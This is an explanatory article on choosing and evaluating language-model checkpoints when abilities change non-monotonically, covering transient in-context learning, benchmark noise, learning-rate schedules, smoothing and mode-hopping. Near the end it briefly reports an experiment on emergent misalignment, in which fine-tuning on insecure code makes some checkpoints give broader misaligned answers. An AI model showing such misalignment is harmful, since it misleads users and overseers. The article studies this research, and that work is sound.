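# Evaluating and selecting checkpoints when capabilities change non-monotonically

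## How can a model gain an ability and lose it again in one training run?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training changes in small steps. At each step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a loss function measures how wrong they are, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower this training loss. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next.

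Developers save copies of a model's parameters at intervals during training. Each copy is a checkpoint, and the ordered series of checkpoints from one run is that run's training trajectory. Pythia, for example, is a family of open language models that researchers often use to study training, and it has 154 checkpoints per run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the schedule as one checkpoint before training begins, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A researcher can load and test any of these checkpoints as a complete model.

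A network can lower its training loss by memorising its training examples, so developers hold some data back. They use a validation set to choose between checkpoints and a test set to evaluate the one they choose. The test set must be separate because the best score among many checkpoints is usually due partly to luck on the particular questions in the validation set.

Large language models first go through a long pre-training stage on broad data. Post-training then shapes the model for use through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs). Within a stage, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, usually follows a schedule. A common schedule raises the rate briefly and then reduces it for the rest of the run. With this reduction, called learning-rate decay, early updates make larger changes to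 the model and late ones make finer corrections.

People usually expect later checkpoints to be better, and for broad averages the expectation is well founded. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports tests of 54 pre-training checkpoints of an open model for mathematics and search, taken between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion tokens. On every benchmark, the last five checkpoints did better on average than the first five, although differences between neighbouring checkpoints reflected sampling noise as much as changes in ability. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual belief that models mature steadily, which people infer from smooth curves of loss and benchmark scores. But individual abilities can rise and fall a good deal while the average changes smoothly.

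### Three patterns of loss

An ability is transient when a model shows it at some checkpoints and has partly or fully lost it by a later one. Its score over the run is then non-monotonic, meaning it rises and falls.

Some abilities build up over a long stretch of training and then decline. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked induction in several Pythia models. Induction is a copying operation in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of a sequence that has started to repeat and predicts whatever came next. In the 70-million-parameter model, the score of the strongest induction component had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens. This score measures an internal component, so it is only indirect evidence of what the model could still do. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar rise and decline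 in analogical reasoning in small models, where the internal structure that supported it broke down as the models began to overfit their training data.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines the reverse order, in which performance dips below chance and later recovers. On a forced-choice test with a repeated name in each sentence, the open model OLMo-1B scored 43.7% after 4 billion tokens and 100% at the end of training. This change is non-monotonic, but the ability is not transient, since the finished model has it.

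The change can also be abrupt. Wen and colleagues call sudden switches between copying a shallow pattern and solving the task "mode-hopping". In one example, a model's accuracy on a toy arithmetic test went from 81% to 0% and back within 40 billion tokens. Other losses are visible only in the results for individual questions, because a model's average score can improve while it starts getting some questions wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* that post-training raised one model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 42.5% to 56.6%, even though 9.2% of the questions went from right to wrong.

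### In-context learning as a worked case

The slow rise and fall has the cleanest controlled evidence, most of it about in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in the prompt to solve a task without changing its parameters. The alternative is in-weights learning, in which the model answers from associations stored in its parameters during training. The two are hard to separate in ordinary text, so Singh, Chan and colleagues built a task that either strategy could solve, and tests that only one of them could pass, in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023).

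The task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The main experiment had 1,600 characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight labelled drawings followed by a ninth, the query, whose label the model had to predict. Three of the eight labelled drawings always showed the same character as the query, and three showed one other character, so the model could not just repeat the most common label. The model could find a matching drawing in the sequence and copy its label. Because each character kept the same label throughout training, the model could also memorise the labels and ignore the eight labelled drawings.

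For the in-context test, each prompt held four drawings of each of two characters, which the researchers randomly labelled 0 and 1. Labels memorised in training therefore didn't help, and chance was 50%. The in-weights test used the training labels, but no drawing in the prompt matched the query, so the model couldn't find the right label by looking back at the prompt. Chance on this test was 1 in 1,600.

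The model was a 12-layer transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Most runs lasted 50 million steps. The learning rate rose to its maximum at step 4,000 and then fell with the inverse square root of the step count, halving each time the count quadrupled. Accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then decayed until the ability had largely gone. Accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. The training loss fell throughout.

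The loss could still fall when the model was already labelling the training queries correctly, because it depends on confidence as well as correctness. It equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, so a move from 99% to 99.9% cuts the loss to about a tenth without changing any answer. Singh and colleagues conjecture that recalling labels from memory can reach a lower loss than working them out from the prompt, a hypothesis they leave for later work. A transformer compares the query with the prompt through attention, which spreads some weight over items that do not match, and a stored association avoids that imprecision. A developer who watched only the training loss would have seen steady progress.

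A short training run can end before an ability starts to decline. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) identified settings that strongly favour in-context learning. Its runs stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, and the ability looked persistent. Singh and colleagues ran the same setting up to a hundred times longer and saw the ability disappear. The earlier paper had recorded declines when some training prompts contained no match for the query. A drift towards answering from memory is unsurprising in that case, since the prompt cannot help with those queries. The new finding was that the ability faded even when the prompt always contained enough information to answer the query.

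Singh and colleagues then varied the set-up. Deeper models did not retain the ability any better, and an 18-layer model peaked lower than the 12-layer one. Training on more characters gave a higher peak and a gentler decline, probably because each character appeared less often and was harder to memorise. A moderately skewed distribution, with a few common characters and many rare ones, delayed the peak considerably, while an extreme skew prevented in-context learning from emerging. In shorter runs with 12,800 characters, the standard test showed no decline, but there was a clear decline on a stricter test, in which the prompt swapped two familiar labels and so contradicted what the model had memorised.

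### Why the ability appears and then gives way

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-layer model to study why in-context learning appears at all if memory replaces it in the end. The model's final strategy was a hybrid that recalled the right label from its parameters, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. In-context learning and the hybrid used nearly the same second layer, which copies a label from the prompt to the output, but they competed because they needed different behaviour from the first layer. In-context learning was slow to develop alone. On data that only in-context learning could solve, training stalled for a long time, but it went quickly once the researchers inserted the second layer from a model that had already settled on the hybrid. The hybrid therefore helps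 in-context learning emerge by developing a second layer that both can use, and later replaces it.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the fading in three settings and explains it without competing circuits, as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. On this account, the model uses a simpler, general strategy early in training and switches to memorising once it has seen enough data to justify the extra complexity.

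Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, go further and treat the general solution as a stage on the way to memorising. Each of their prompts contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) from a hidden linear rule, y = β·x plus noise, and the learner must predict y for a new x. Training uses a fixed pool of T rules, β₁ to β_T. The predictor with the lowest possible training error takes a weighted average of the answers that these T rules would give, where rule t has the weight

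wₜ = exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − βₜ·xᵢ)² / 2ε²)

and ε is the size of the noise. A rule gets a large weight if it fits the examples in the prompt. This predictor can only blend rules it has already met, so it does badly on a new one. The best predictor for new rules ignores the pool and fits a line to the prompt by ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

Turnbull and Simon show that the second predictor is approximately the first, memorising predictor without its finer detail. Written as a polynomial, the memorising predictor has low-degree terms that depend on broad statistics of the pool and high-degree terms that pick out individual rules. Their learner, a kernel machine (a simpler method than a neural network, with fixed features), learns the low-degree terms first. With a pool of 16 rules, error on those rules fell steadily as data increased, while error on new rules fell and then rose. A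 kernel machine cannot form circuits, so an ability can fade without competition between circuits, though such competition may still be the cause in transformers. Their theory describes how error changes with the amount of training data, whereas Singh and colleagues plotted changes over training steps.

### Cases in which the ability persists

A model's in-context ability does not always fade. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the outcome depends on whether memorising answers or inferring them from the prompt predicts better in the end. The error of memorised answers shrinks as the model meets more examples of the same input, while irrelevant labels in the prompt keep the error of in-context answers above a minimum. When inputs were noisy enough to make memorising unreliable, the paper's model kept its in-context ability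 however much data it had. The researchers also trained models for millions of steps on tasks that both strategies could solve perfectly. The ability did not fade on synthetic data, and it weakened but did not disappear on Omniglot.

Several interventions have preserved in-context learning in small models. In the 2023 experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, removed the decline over the period tested, but the model then memorised little, and too strong a penalty brought the decline back. In the 2025 study of the two strategies, in-context learning lasted when the prompt included an exact copy of the query drawing, which made matching easier. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the architecture to encode the prompt's examples and the query separately, and obtained both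 abilities together on synthetic tasks.

There is less evidence from full language models. Singh and colleagues did not test any in 2023, but they suggested that natural language, with its huge vocabulary and many rare words, may postpone the decline beyond the length of ordinary training runs. In 2024, Chan, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight statements of where a person lives, then gave it prompts that placed each person in an invented city. The original model named the invented city all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorised city twice and gave another name twice. New memories can therefore override the prompt in a real language model, but this result came from deliberate fine-tuning on a few facts, which is very different from a gradual loss during pre-training.

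### The decisions at stake

The possibility of such losses complicates decisions that would be simple if every ability improved together. Developers have to decide when to stop training. Singh and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be right to end a run while the training loss is still falling, which requires a validation score for the ability and a rule for acting on it. Developers also have to choose whether to keep the last checkpoint, an earlier one or an average of several. The checkpoint that scores best before post-training may not be the best one to build on, because post-training will change it again. Forecasting is harder too, since extrapolating the in-context curve from its first 500,000 steps would have missed the decline. The timing of tests also matters, because the results won't show an ability that appears and disappears between two tests.

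## How can a real change in ability be told apart from noise?

When a benchmark score falls from 52% to 50% between two checkpoints, the model may have lost part of an ability, its answers to a few borderline questions may have changed from right to wrong by chance, or the checkpoints may come from different points in the learning-rate schedule. A collapse as large as the one Wen and colleagues found in toy arithmetic is far larger than ordinary measurement error. But many changes on standard benchmarks are only a few points, so a developer needs to estimate the noise before acting on them.

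### Errors that come from the test

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. If a model would answer a proportion p of all such questions correctly, its score on n of them has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error of a checkpoint's score is √(0.25 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the score measures the model's ability only to within about 4.4 points. If two checkpoints are tested on separate sets of 500 questions, the variances of their scores add, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of 3.2 points.

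Checkpoints normally face the same questions, which allows a sharper comparison. Questions that both checkpoints get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If the later checkpoint gains g questions and loses l, the change is (g − l) / n, and its standard error is

√(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n

Suppose the later checkpoint gains 35 of the 500 questions and loses 25. The score rises by 10 / 500, or 2 points, with a standard error of √59.8 / 500, or about 1.5 points. This error is half that of the unpaired comparison, but the change is still only 1.3 standard errors. If each of the 60 changed answers were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. At the same rates of gain and loss, the test would need about 1,200 questions for a 2-point change to reach two standard errors.

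The two averages don't show how many questions were gained and how many were lost. A checkpoint that gained 10 questions and lost none would also have risen by 2 points, but with a standard error of only 0.6. Developers therefore need to keep the result for every question. The formula assumes the questions are independent, but ten questions about one passage may all flip together, so a test made of such groups has a larger error than its length suggests.

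Random sampling of answers adds another source of error. Language models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same checkpoint can score differently on two runs of the same test. Averaging the scores of k answers per question divides this part of the variance by k, but doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of questions. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but scores can still differ between nearly identical checkpoints, because a tiny shift in the parameters may change an early token and, with it, the rest of the answer.

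The answer format can also produce a spurious change. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used a second format for multiple-choice questions because their models of up to a billion parameters scored at chance when choosing between labelled options. The second format compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer. A sudden rise in scores on the labelled format may mean that the model has learned to use the labels, with little change in what it knows. Exact-match scoring can similarly mark a correct number wrong because it appears inside an unexpected phrase. Reading some of the answers newly marked wrong is a quick way to check for this.

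### Variation between checkpoints and between runs

A longer test reduces the error from the choice of questions, but scores also vary because the model keeps changing during training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Heineman and colleagues observed a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. Checkpoint noise is the part of this variation that doesn't reflect a lasting change in ability.

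In 30 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest values are usually about four standard deviations apart, so a range of 1.7 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4. Even if the model's ability had not changed, the highest of the 30 scores would usually be about two standard deviations above the average, and the score after it would probably be lower. A search for a peak followed by a decline would therefore find one without any change in ability.

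Adding questions to a benchmark helps reduce noise, but Heineman and colleagues found diminishing returns on some benchmarks after about 1,000 questions. AutoBencher, a test written by a language model, had the highest checkpoint noise of the benchmarks they compared for size, despite having more than 30,000 questions. A sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy, an easier set of science questions, had less noise.

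A paired comparison shows only whether two checkpoints differ on questions of a certain kind. Even a real difference may be gone a thousand steps later, so evidence of a lasting change has to come from the surrounding checkpoints.

Heineman and colleagues define noise as the standard deviation of the scores m₁ to mₙ at the last n checkpoints of a run, divided by their mean m̄:

noise = √(Σᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1)) / m̄

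Signal is the largest gap between the final scores s of any two models in a group trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the group's mean score s̄:

signal = maxⱼ,ₖ |sⱼ − sₖ| / s̄

A developer choosing a benchmark to compare models would first want to know its signal-to-noise ratio. For the smallest model in the open OLMo 2 family, the ratio was about 40 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. On a 500-problem mathematics test it was 0.9, meaning that the gap between the best and worst models in the group was smaller than one standard deviation of a single model's score fluctuations. The ratio also depends on model size. On HellaSwag it fell to about 8 at 32 billion parameters, mainly because the competing models had similar scores.

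For a rise and fall within one run, the noise term matters more than the ratio. Multiplying the noise term by the mean score gives a standard deviation in points. For example, a benchmark with noise of 0.02 and a mean score of 50% has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the difference between two independent checkpoints has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. This calculation treats the last n scores as fluctuations around a fixed level, so if the model is still improving, the trend inflates the estimate.

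The estimate also requires enough checkpoints. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, Heineman and colleagues found that 20 checkpoints usually gave a standard deviation within 20% of the one calculated from 30. But the 20 were a subset of the 30, so much of the agreement was inevitable. With 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the estimated standard deviation would fall within 20% of the true value only about four times in five.

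Training a model again with different random starting parameters, or with the same data in a different order, also changes its scores. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders, and compared this variation with late-checkpoint noise across their benchmarks. The R², which would be 1 for a perfect linear relationship, was 0.82 for starting parameters, 0.86 for data order, and 0.95 for checkpoint-to-checkpoint variation over the whole run. Late-checkpoint noise is therefore a guide to which benchmarks are unstable, and measuring it takes less compute than training more models. It can't show whether a particular dip would recur if the model were trained again, so a general claim about training still requires a second run.

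### Larger models are not reliably steadier

These fluctuations can persist in larger models. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested seven models from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. In the largest model, scores kept fluctuating in every category of task except translation. Answers to many individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong, even late in training.

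Their main measure is the mean total variation, the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next. If L(θₜ) is the score at checkpoint t and there are m checkpoints, then

MTV = (1 / (m − 1)) Σₜ |L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ)|

where t runs from 1 to m − 1. Scores of 50, 52, 49 and 51 have changes of 2, 3 and 2 points, so their mean total variation is 2.3, although the score has risen by only 1 point overall. Nishida and colleagues calculated the measure over the last 20% of checkpoints, where developers usually choose a model. They found no consistent fall with size in multiple-choice questions, logical inference or exam questions. A second measure, which compared the outputs of neighbouring checkpoints without checking whether they were correct, gave the same result.

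The comparison between model sizes is slightly uneven. Models with up to 1.8 billion parameters processed about 2.1 billion tokens between regular checkpoints, while the larger ones processed about 4.2 billion because their batches were twice as big. Dividing by the number of intervals does not correct for their length, so the wider spacing could have hidden a modest gain in stability in the larger models.

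The OLMo 2 results from Heineman and colleagues are also mixed. Noise on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.153 for the smallest model to 0.024 for the 32-billion-parameter one. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it was 0.010, 0.023, 0.006 and 0.012 in order of increasing model size. This measure divides by the mean score, so it falls when a model improves, even if its score fluctuates by the same number of points. Developers still need a separate noise estimate for a large model.

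Averages over many tasks usually vary less between checkpoints than scores on individual tasks. In the 13-billion-parameter model of Nishida and colleagues, the standard deviation over the last fifth of checkpoints was 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions but only 0.6 for the overall score. However, an overall score can hide the loss of a single ability.

### Jumps caused by the learning-rate schedule

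Repeated testing won't remove every spurious change, because some have a systematic cause. While the learning rate is high, each update tends to overshoot, so the parameters keep moving around a good solution without settling into it. Learning-rate decay lets them settle, and the loss then usually falls quickly. Benchmark scores may rise as well.

A checkpoint taken before the learning rate decays can therefore score lower than the same model after a short decay, even if it had already learned most of what the task requires. On a graph, this looks like an ability that appeared late in training.

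How much this affects a comparison depends on the learning rate schedule. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. Checkpoints from the constant stretch are comparable with one another, but not with the final one. A cosine schedule lowers the rate along a smooth curve for almost the whole run, so each checkpoint has had a different amount of decay, and the halfway checkpoint is not equivalent to the end of a run half as long.

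Developers can check for this by returning to an earlier checkpoint, starting a separate branch of training and applying the decay there. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used such branches to compare eight training set-ups. For each one, the researchers resumed from the constant-rate checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and trained for about 20% as many steps as the constant stretch had lasted. After t of T decay steps, they multiplied the peak learning rate by

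1 − √(t / T)

The rate had fallen to half its peak a quarter of the way through the decay and to 29% of its peak by the midpoint. The other settings, including the batch size, stayed the same.

To check a suspicious jump, a developer can apply the same learning-rate decay to two checkpoints from the constant-rate stretch, one early and one late. If both models have the ability after the decay, the early checkpoint was already close to having it, and the schedule explains much of the jump. If only the later one does, the model probably gained the ability between the two checkpoints. The decay runs have to be short, because they involve further training and the model could learn the ability during them.

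The branches being compared also need the same learning-rate decay procedure. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) tried different decay shapes from a common starting point. With a square-root shape, results became slightly worse when the researchers reset the optimiser's stored statistics or switched off weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. With some other shapes, switching off weight decay improved the results. A small difference between two branches could therefore come from differences in the decay procedure.

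Comparing checkpoints only at the same learning rate takes less compute. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) offers some support for this approach. It ranked runs with different warm-up lengths by validation loss, just before decay and again after it. The order mostly stayed the same, except at intermediate branch points and higher peak learning rates, where decay favoured longer warm-ups. But rankings by loss may hold even when a benchmark score jumps in every run.

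A change in the training data can produce a late jump too. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara et al., 2026) describes a family of Japanese models that switched to training data with more mathematics and code after 6.3 trillion tokens. Any rise in mathematics scores after such a switch may be real learning, but it does not continue the earlier trend. Training a branch on the old data with the new learning rate can separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate.

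### What smoothing reveals and hides

Averaging scores over several checkpoints can reverse a conclusion. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models benefit from a brief first stage of training on artificial bracket sequences. They compared runs with and without this stage on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered, ungrammatical one.

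In one pair of runs with 500-million-parameter models, the model that had trained on brackets led by 2.93 points at the final checkpoint. Averaged over six checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 10,000, it trailed by 0.28 points. It led at only two of the six, and it trailed by an average of 0.92 points over the five before the last. A researcher who tested only the last checkpoint would have reported a sizeable gain in grammar.

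In six of 12 combinations of model size and training data, the final checkpoint and the six-checkpoint average gave different directions for the BLiMP effect. They always gave the same direction for the average of ten other benchmarks. The two estimates differed by 0.54 points on average for those benchmarks, compared with 1.50 points for BLiMP, so the amount of averaging needed depends on the benchmark.

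The 2.93-point gain could be a real effect that appears only after the learning rate has fully decayed, since the final checkpoint was the only one where it had. The other runs count against a general effect of this kind, because across the six disagreements the bracket-trained model was ahead at the final checkpoint three times and behind three times. When Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one 3-billion-parameter comparison with three random seeds, the average BLiMP effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the gain on the ten other benchmarks stayed between 1.7 and 1.9.

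If the noise in each checkpoint's score is independent and has a standard deviation of s, averaging the scores of k checkpoints reduces it to s / √k. Averaging nine scores therefore cuts the noise to a third. Neighbouring checkpoints often share some of their fluctuations, so the real reduction may be smaller. Averaging scores is different from averaging the checkpoints' parameters, which creates a new model.

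Smoothing also shrinks any real change that is shorter than the window. Suppose an ability drops by d points for j checkpoints and then recovers. In an average over k checkpoints, where k is larger than j, the drop appears as only d × j / k points. A fall from 80% to 20% at a single checkpoint becomes a 12-point dip in a five-checkpoint average, and the dip extends over five averages. With a window of 20, it shrinks to 3 points.

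Smoothing shrinks the noise as well as the drop, so it helps to compare the two. The drop is d / s standard deviations deep in the original scores and d × j / (s√k) in the smoothed ones. Smoothing makes the drop easier to detect only if the drop lasts longer than √k checkpoints, which is three checkpoints for a window of nine. A wide window suits an ability that fades slowly, as in-context learning did in the experiments of Singh and colleagues. It is a poor choice for mode-hopping, which can be over within a few checkpoints.

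A sensible compromise is to plot both the original and smoothed scores and retest any checkpoint that stands out. Testing it on new questions and sampling repeated answers can show whether it really performs differently. Finding out how long the difference lasted requires neighbouring checkpoints, and a developer who did not save them would have to train again.

### What scores from probabilities add

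Unlike the training loss, accuracy doesn't reflect the model's confidence. On a question with two options, a fall from 51% to 49% in the probability of the right answer turns a correct response into an error. A fall from 95% to 5% has the same effect on accuracy, but is a much larger change in the model. Many of the flips between neighbouring checkpoints could come from small changes in probability, like the fall from 51% to 49%.

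Bits per byte is a common score that keeps this information. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower values are better. Suppose a ten-byte answer has a probability of 1 in 1,024 at one checkpoint and 1 in 32 at a later one. The score improves from 1.0 to 0.5, but if the model still assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer, its accuracy on that question remains zero.

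Heineman and colleagues found that bits per byte had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the usual score on most benchmarks. In billion-parameter models, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The improvement was especially large on tasks that small models could hardly do. Min (2026) also found, in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, that bits per byte generally gave smoother trends than accuracy, which varied considerably between checkpoints in small models.

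A steadier measure can still miss the ability of interest. Bits per byte depends on one wording of the correct answer, and a model may assign a higher probability to another wording that is just as good. It also leaves out the competing answers, so it can improve even when the probability of a wrong answer rises more than that of the right one.

In one of Min's comparisons, the two measures ranked a pair of models differently. One model was trained with DiLoCo, a method in which groups of processors train separately and combine their results at intervals. The other was trained conventionally with smaller batches. After the same number of updates, the DiLoCo model scored higher on HellaSwag (45.8% against 40.7%) but slightly worse on bits per byte (0.903 against 0.898), which is based on the model's probabilities.

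Probability scores are therefore most useful alongside accuracy. If accuracy falls while the probabilities of the correct answers barely move, borderline questions are a likely explanation. If both fall sharply over several checkpoints, noise is much less likely, although a change in the learning rate or the training data could still have caused both drops.

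## What is missed when only the final checkpoint, or a few, are tested?

A test of the final checkpoint measures the model that users will get, and for many purposes that is enough. It does not show which abilities the model had earlier and lost, or whether the final score is typical of nearby checkpoints. Both matter to anyone who might build on or release an earlier checkpoint, or draw conclusions about how training works.

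*Hubble* (2025) describes a suite of models for studying memorisation, whose developers inserted chosen passages into the training data. In four runs, they limited the insertions to one part of training and tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps up to step 48,000. Recall of passages inserted 256 times rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended and then decayed. Models trained on the passages early did worse on memorisation tests than models trained on them late. Testing only the final checkpoint would understate how much the first group had once memorised.

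Testing a few more checkpoints can still leave most of a run unobserved. *How2Everything* (2026), which evaluates how well models write how-to procedures, tested eight pre-training checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, an open model. The score rose from each checkpoint to the next, from 6.21 to 31.00, but each of the last four gaps between tests covered about a fifth of pre-training. Wen and colleagues worked with the hundreds of checkpoints that OLMo 3's developers released, and found repeated collapses on other tasks. The two results are compatible, since a broad score can rise steadily while a narrow ability is repeatedly lost and regained. However, eight tests could easily have missed a brief collapse in procedure writing too.

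### Mode-hopping in OLMo 3 and Apertus

Wen and colleagues tested two open model families, OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus at 8 and 70 billion. They used only checkpoints from general pre-training, when the data came in random order, so a planned change in the data could not explain a sudden change in behaviour. Undertraining was also an unlikely cause, because the models' training budgets were 9 to 90 times the size given by a standard rule for models of their size.

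The researchers designed six prompting tests in which a shallow pattern leads to one answer and the task itself to another.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Shallow answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | Reviews or questions with their usual labels swapped | The usual label | The swapped label |
| Repeated answers | Solved problems that all have the same answer | That answer again | The new problem's own answer |
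| Successive answers | Solved problems whose answers form a sequence | The next item in the sequence | The new problem's own answer |
| Surprising claims | Obviously true and obviously false claims, then a surprising one | What sounds true | What is true |
| Intuitive answers | A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer, and no examples | The tempting answer | The answer from working it out |
| Personas | 90 to 102 minor facts about an unnamed historical figure | An answer that doesn't fit the figure | An answer that requires identifying the figure |

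A short version of the successive-answers prompt lists 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, and ends with 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence of answers gives 4, and a model that subtracts gives 8. The full test uses 32 solved examples before each of 494 questions. Wen and colleagues found that the larger OLMo 3 model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

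The standard error is only 1.8 points with 494 questions and 81% accuracy, so an unlucky choice of questions can't explain the fall. But the questions are not independent. They all follow examples with the same counting pattern, so a single change in how the model responds to that pattern could make every answer wrong. The collapse is strong evidence that the model changed, but it is closer to one observation than to 494 independent ones.

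The smaller models were often steadier because they rarely solved the task. OLMo 3 7B stayed near 0% throughout pre-training on a letter-counting version of the repeated-answers test. On film reviews with swapped labels, small models used the usual labels, while large ones often followed the examples. Apertus also switched back and forth on the prompting tests, so the behaviour is not unique to one developer's training run.

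In the persona test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model had to identify Adolf Hitler from facts such as his dog's name. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, it named him about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Evidently, the model could identify him without reliably recalling related facts. But each persona had only five test questions. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each, so the score for those five is precise, but there is great uncertainty about how the model would do on others.

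Wen and colleagues also looked for mode-hopping after fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained checkpoints on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, then asked them to identify it. Another tested for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broader bad behaviour. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same examples of insecure code and measured the change in the probability it gave to misaligned answers to general questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over pre-training.

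A researcher who ran the experiment on one checkpoint could therefore report an effect that goes in the opposite direction at most of the others. The changes of sign are weaker evidence than the arithmetic collapse, because the negative effects were small and a small effect can change sign with little change in the model. A safety claim based on fine-tuning one checkpoint still needs to be tested on several others. This takes a lot of compute, because each extra checkpoint must be fine-tuned before it can be tested.

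### Which other explanations remain?

To check whether scores swing like this on every test, the researchers ran ten ordinary benchmarks with the same method and found that accuracy stayed stable throughout pre-training. Some benchmarks used the same kind of sentiment and topic questions as the flipped-answers test, but with correct labels. The models had no general difficulty with such questions, and their accuracy became unstable when the examples conflicted with a familiar pattern.

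The scoring method could also cause the swings, since accuracy can exaggerate small changes in probability. Wen and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and the swings remained. For every test except the personas, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so the swings in those tests did not come from the model failing to write an answer in the expected format.

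Even with these controls, a fairly small internal change could have a large visible effect. A language model turns internal scores into probabilities, and with two possible answers, the difference between their scores is the log-odds. If the log-odds fall from 1.5 to −1.5, the probability of the correct answer falls from 82% to 18%. An equal fall from 8 to 5 only reduces it from 99.97% to 99.3%. Ordinary benchmarks may look stable because the answers have wide margins, while tests with two competing answers keep the model near the point where both are equally likely. Plotting the log-odds would help distinguish a large internal change from a small one near that point.

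Wen and colleagues also considered whether the training updates themselves were causing the swings. They loaded the saved optimiser state, trained a checkpoint for one more step on random pre-training documents, and tested it again. Its answer probabilities hardly changed, even with a learning rate of 0.01. This rules out a collapse that any single update could cause or undo. But thousands of updates separate checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, so a slower oscillation could still develop between them. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

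The model's scores on different sets of questions did not all rise and fall together. On the flipped-answers test, the correlation between scores across checkpoints was only 0.43 for two collections of film reviews, and close to zero for sentiment and topic questions. Scores on paraphrased versions of the same collection did rise and fall together. The instability therefore seems to depend on the particular pattern in the prompt, and a good result on one test at some checkpoint is weak evidence of how the model would do on the others.

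Measurements of the model's internals could not replace the tests. The researchers tried several statistics of its activations and gradients, using the layer that best predicted performance for each one. The average correlations with performance were between 0.35 and 0.56, but a random measure reached 0.4 under the same procedure.

### The capacity explanation

Wen and colleagues suggest that mode-hopping occurs because a model has limited capacity for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a computation. On their account, circuits that solve a task in general compete for this capacity with circuits for shallow patterns that the model learned early, and the data the model trains on between two checkpoints may determine which circuits dominate.

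They offer two kinds of evidence. Larger models solved the tasks more often, as one would expect if space were scarce, although they still hopped on harder tasks. The researchers also continued training one OLMo 3 checkpoint on different selections of its pre-training data. Its performance on the arithmetic test kept hopping when the data was chosen at random. The model settled on the pattern when trained on data that had encouraged pattern-matching in the original run, and on the arithmetic when trained on data that had encouraged the general solution.

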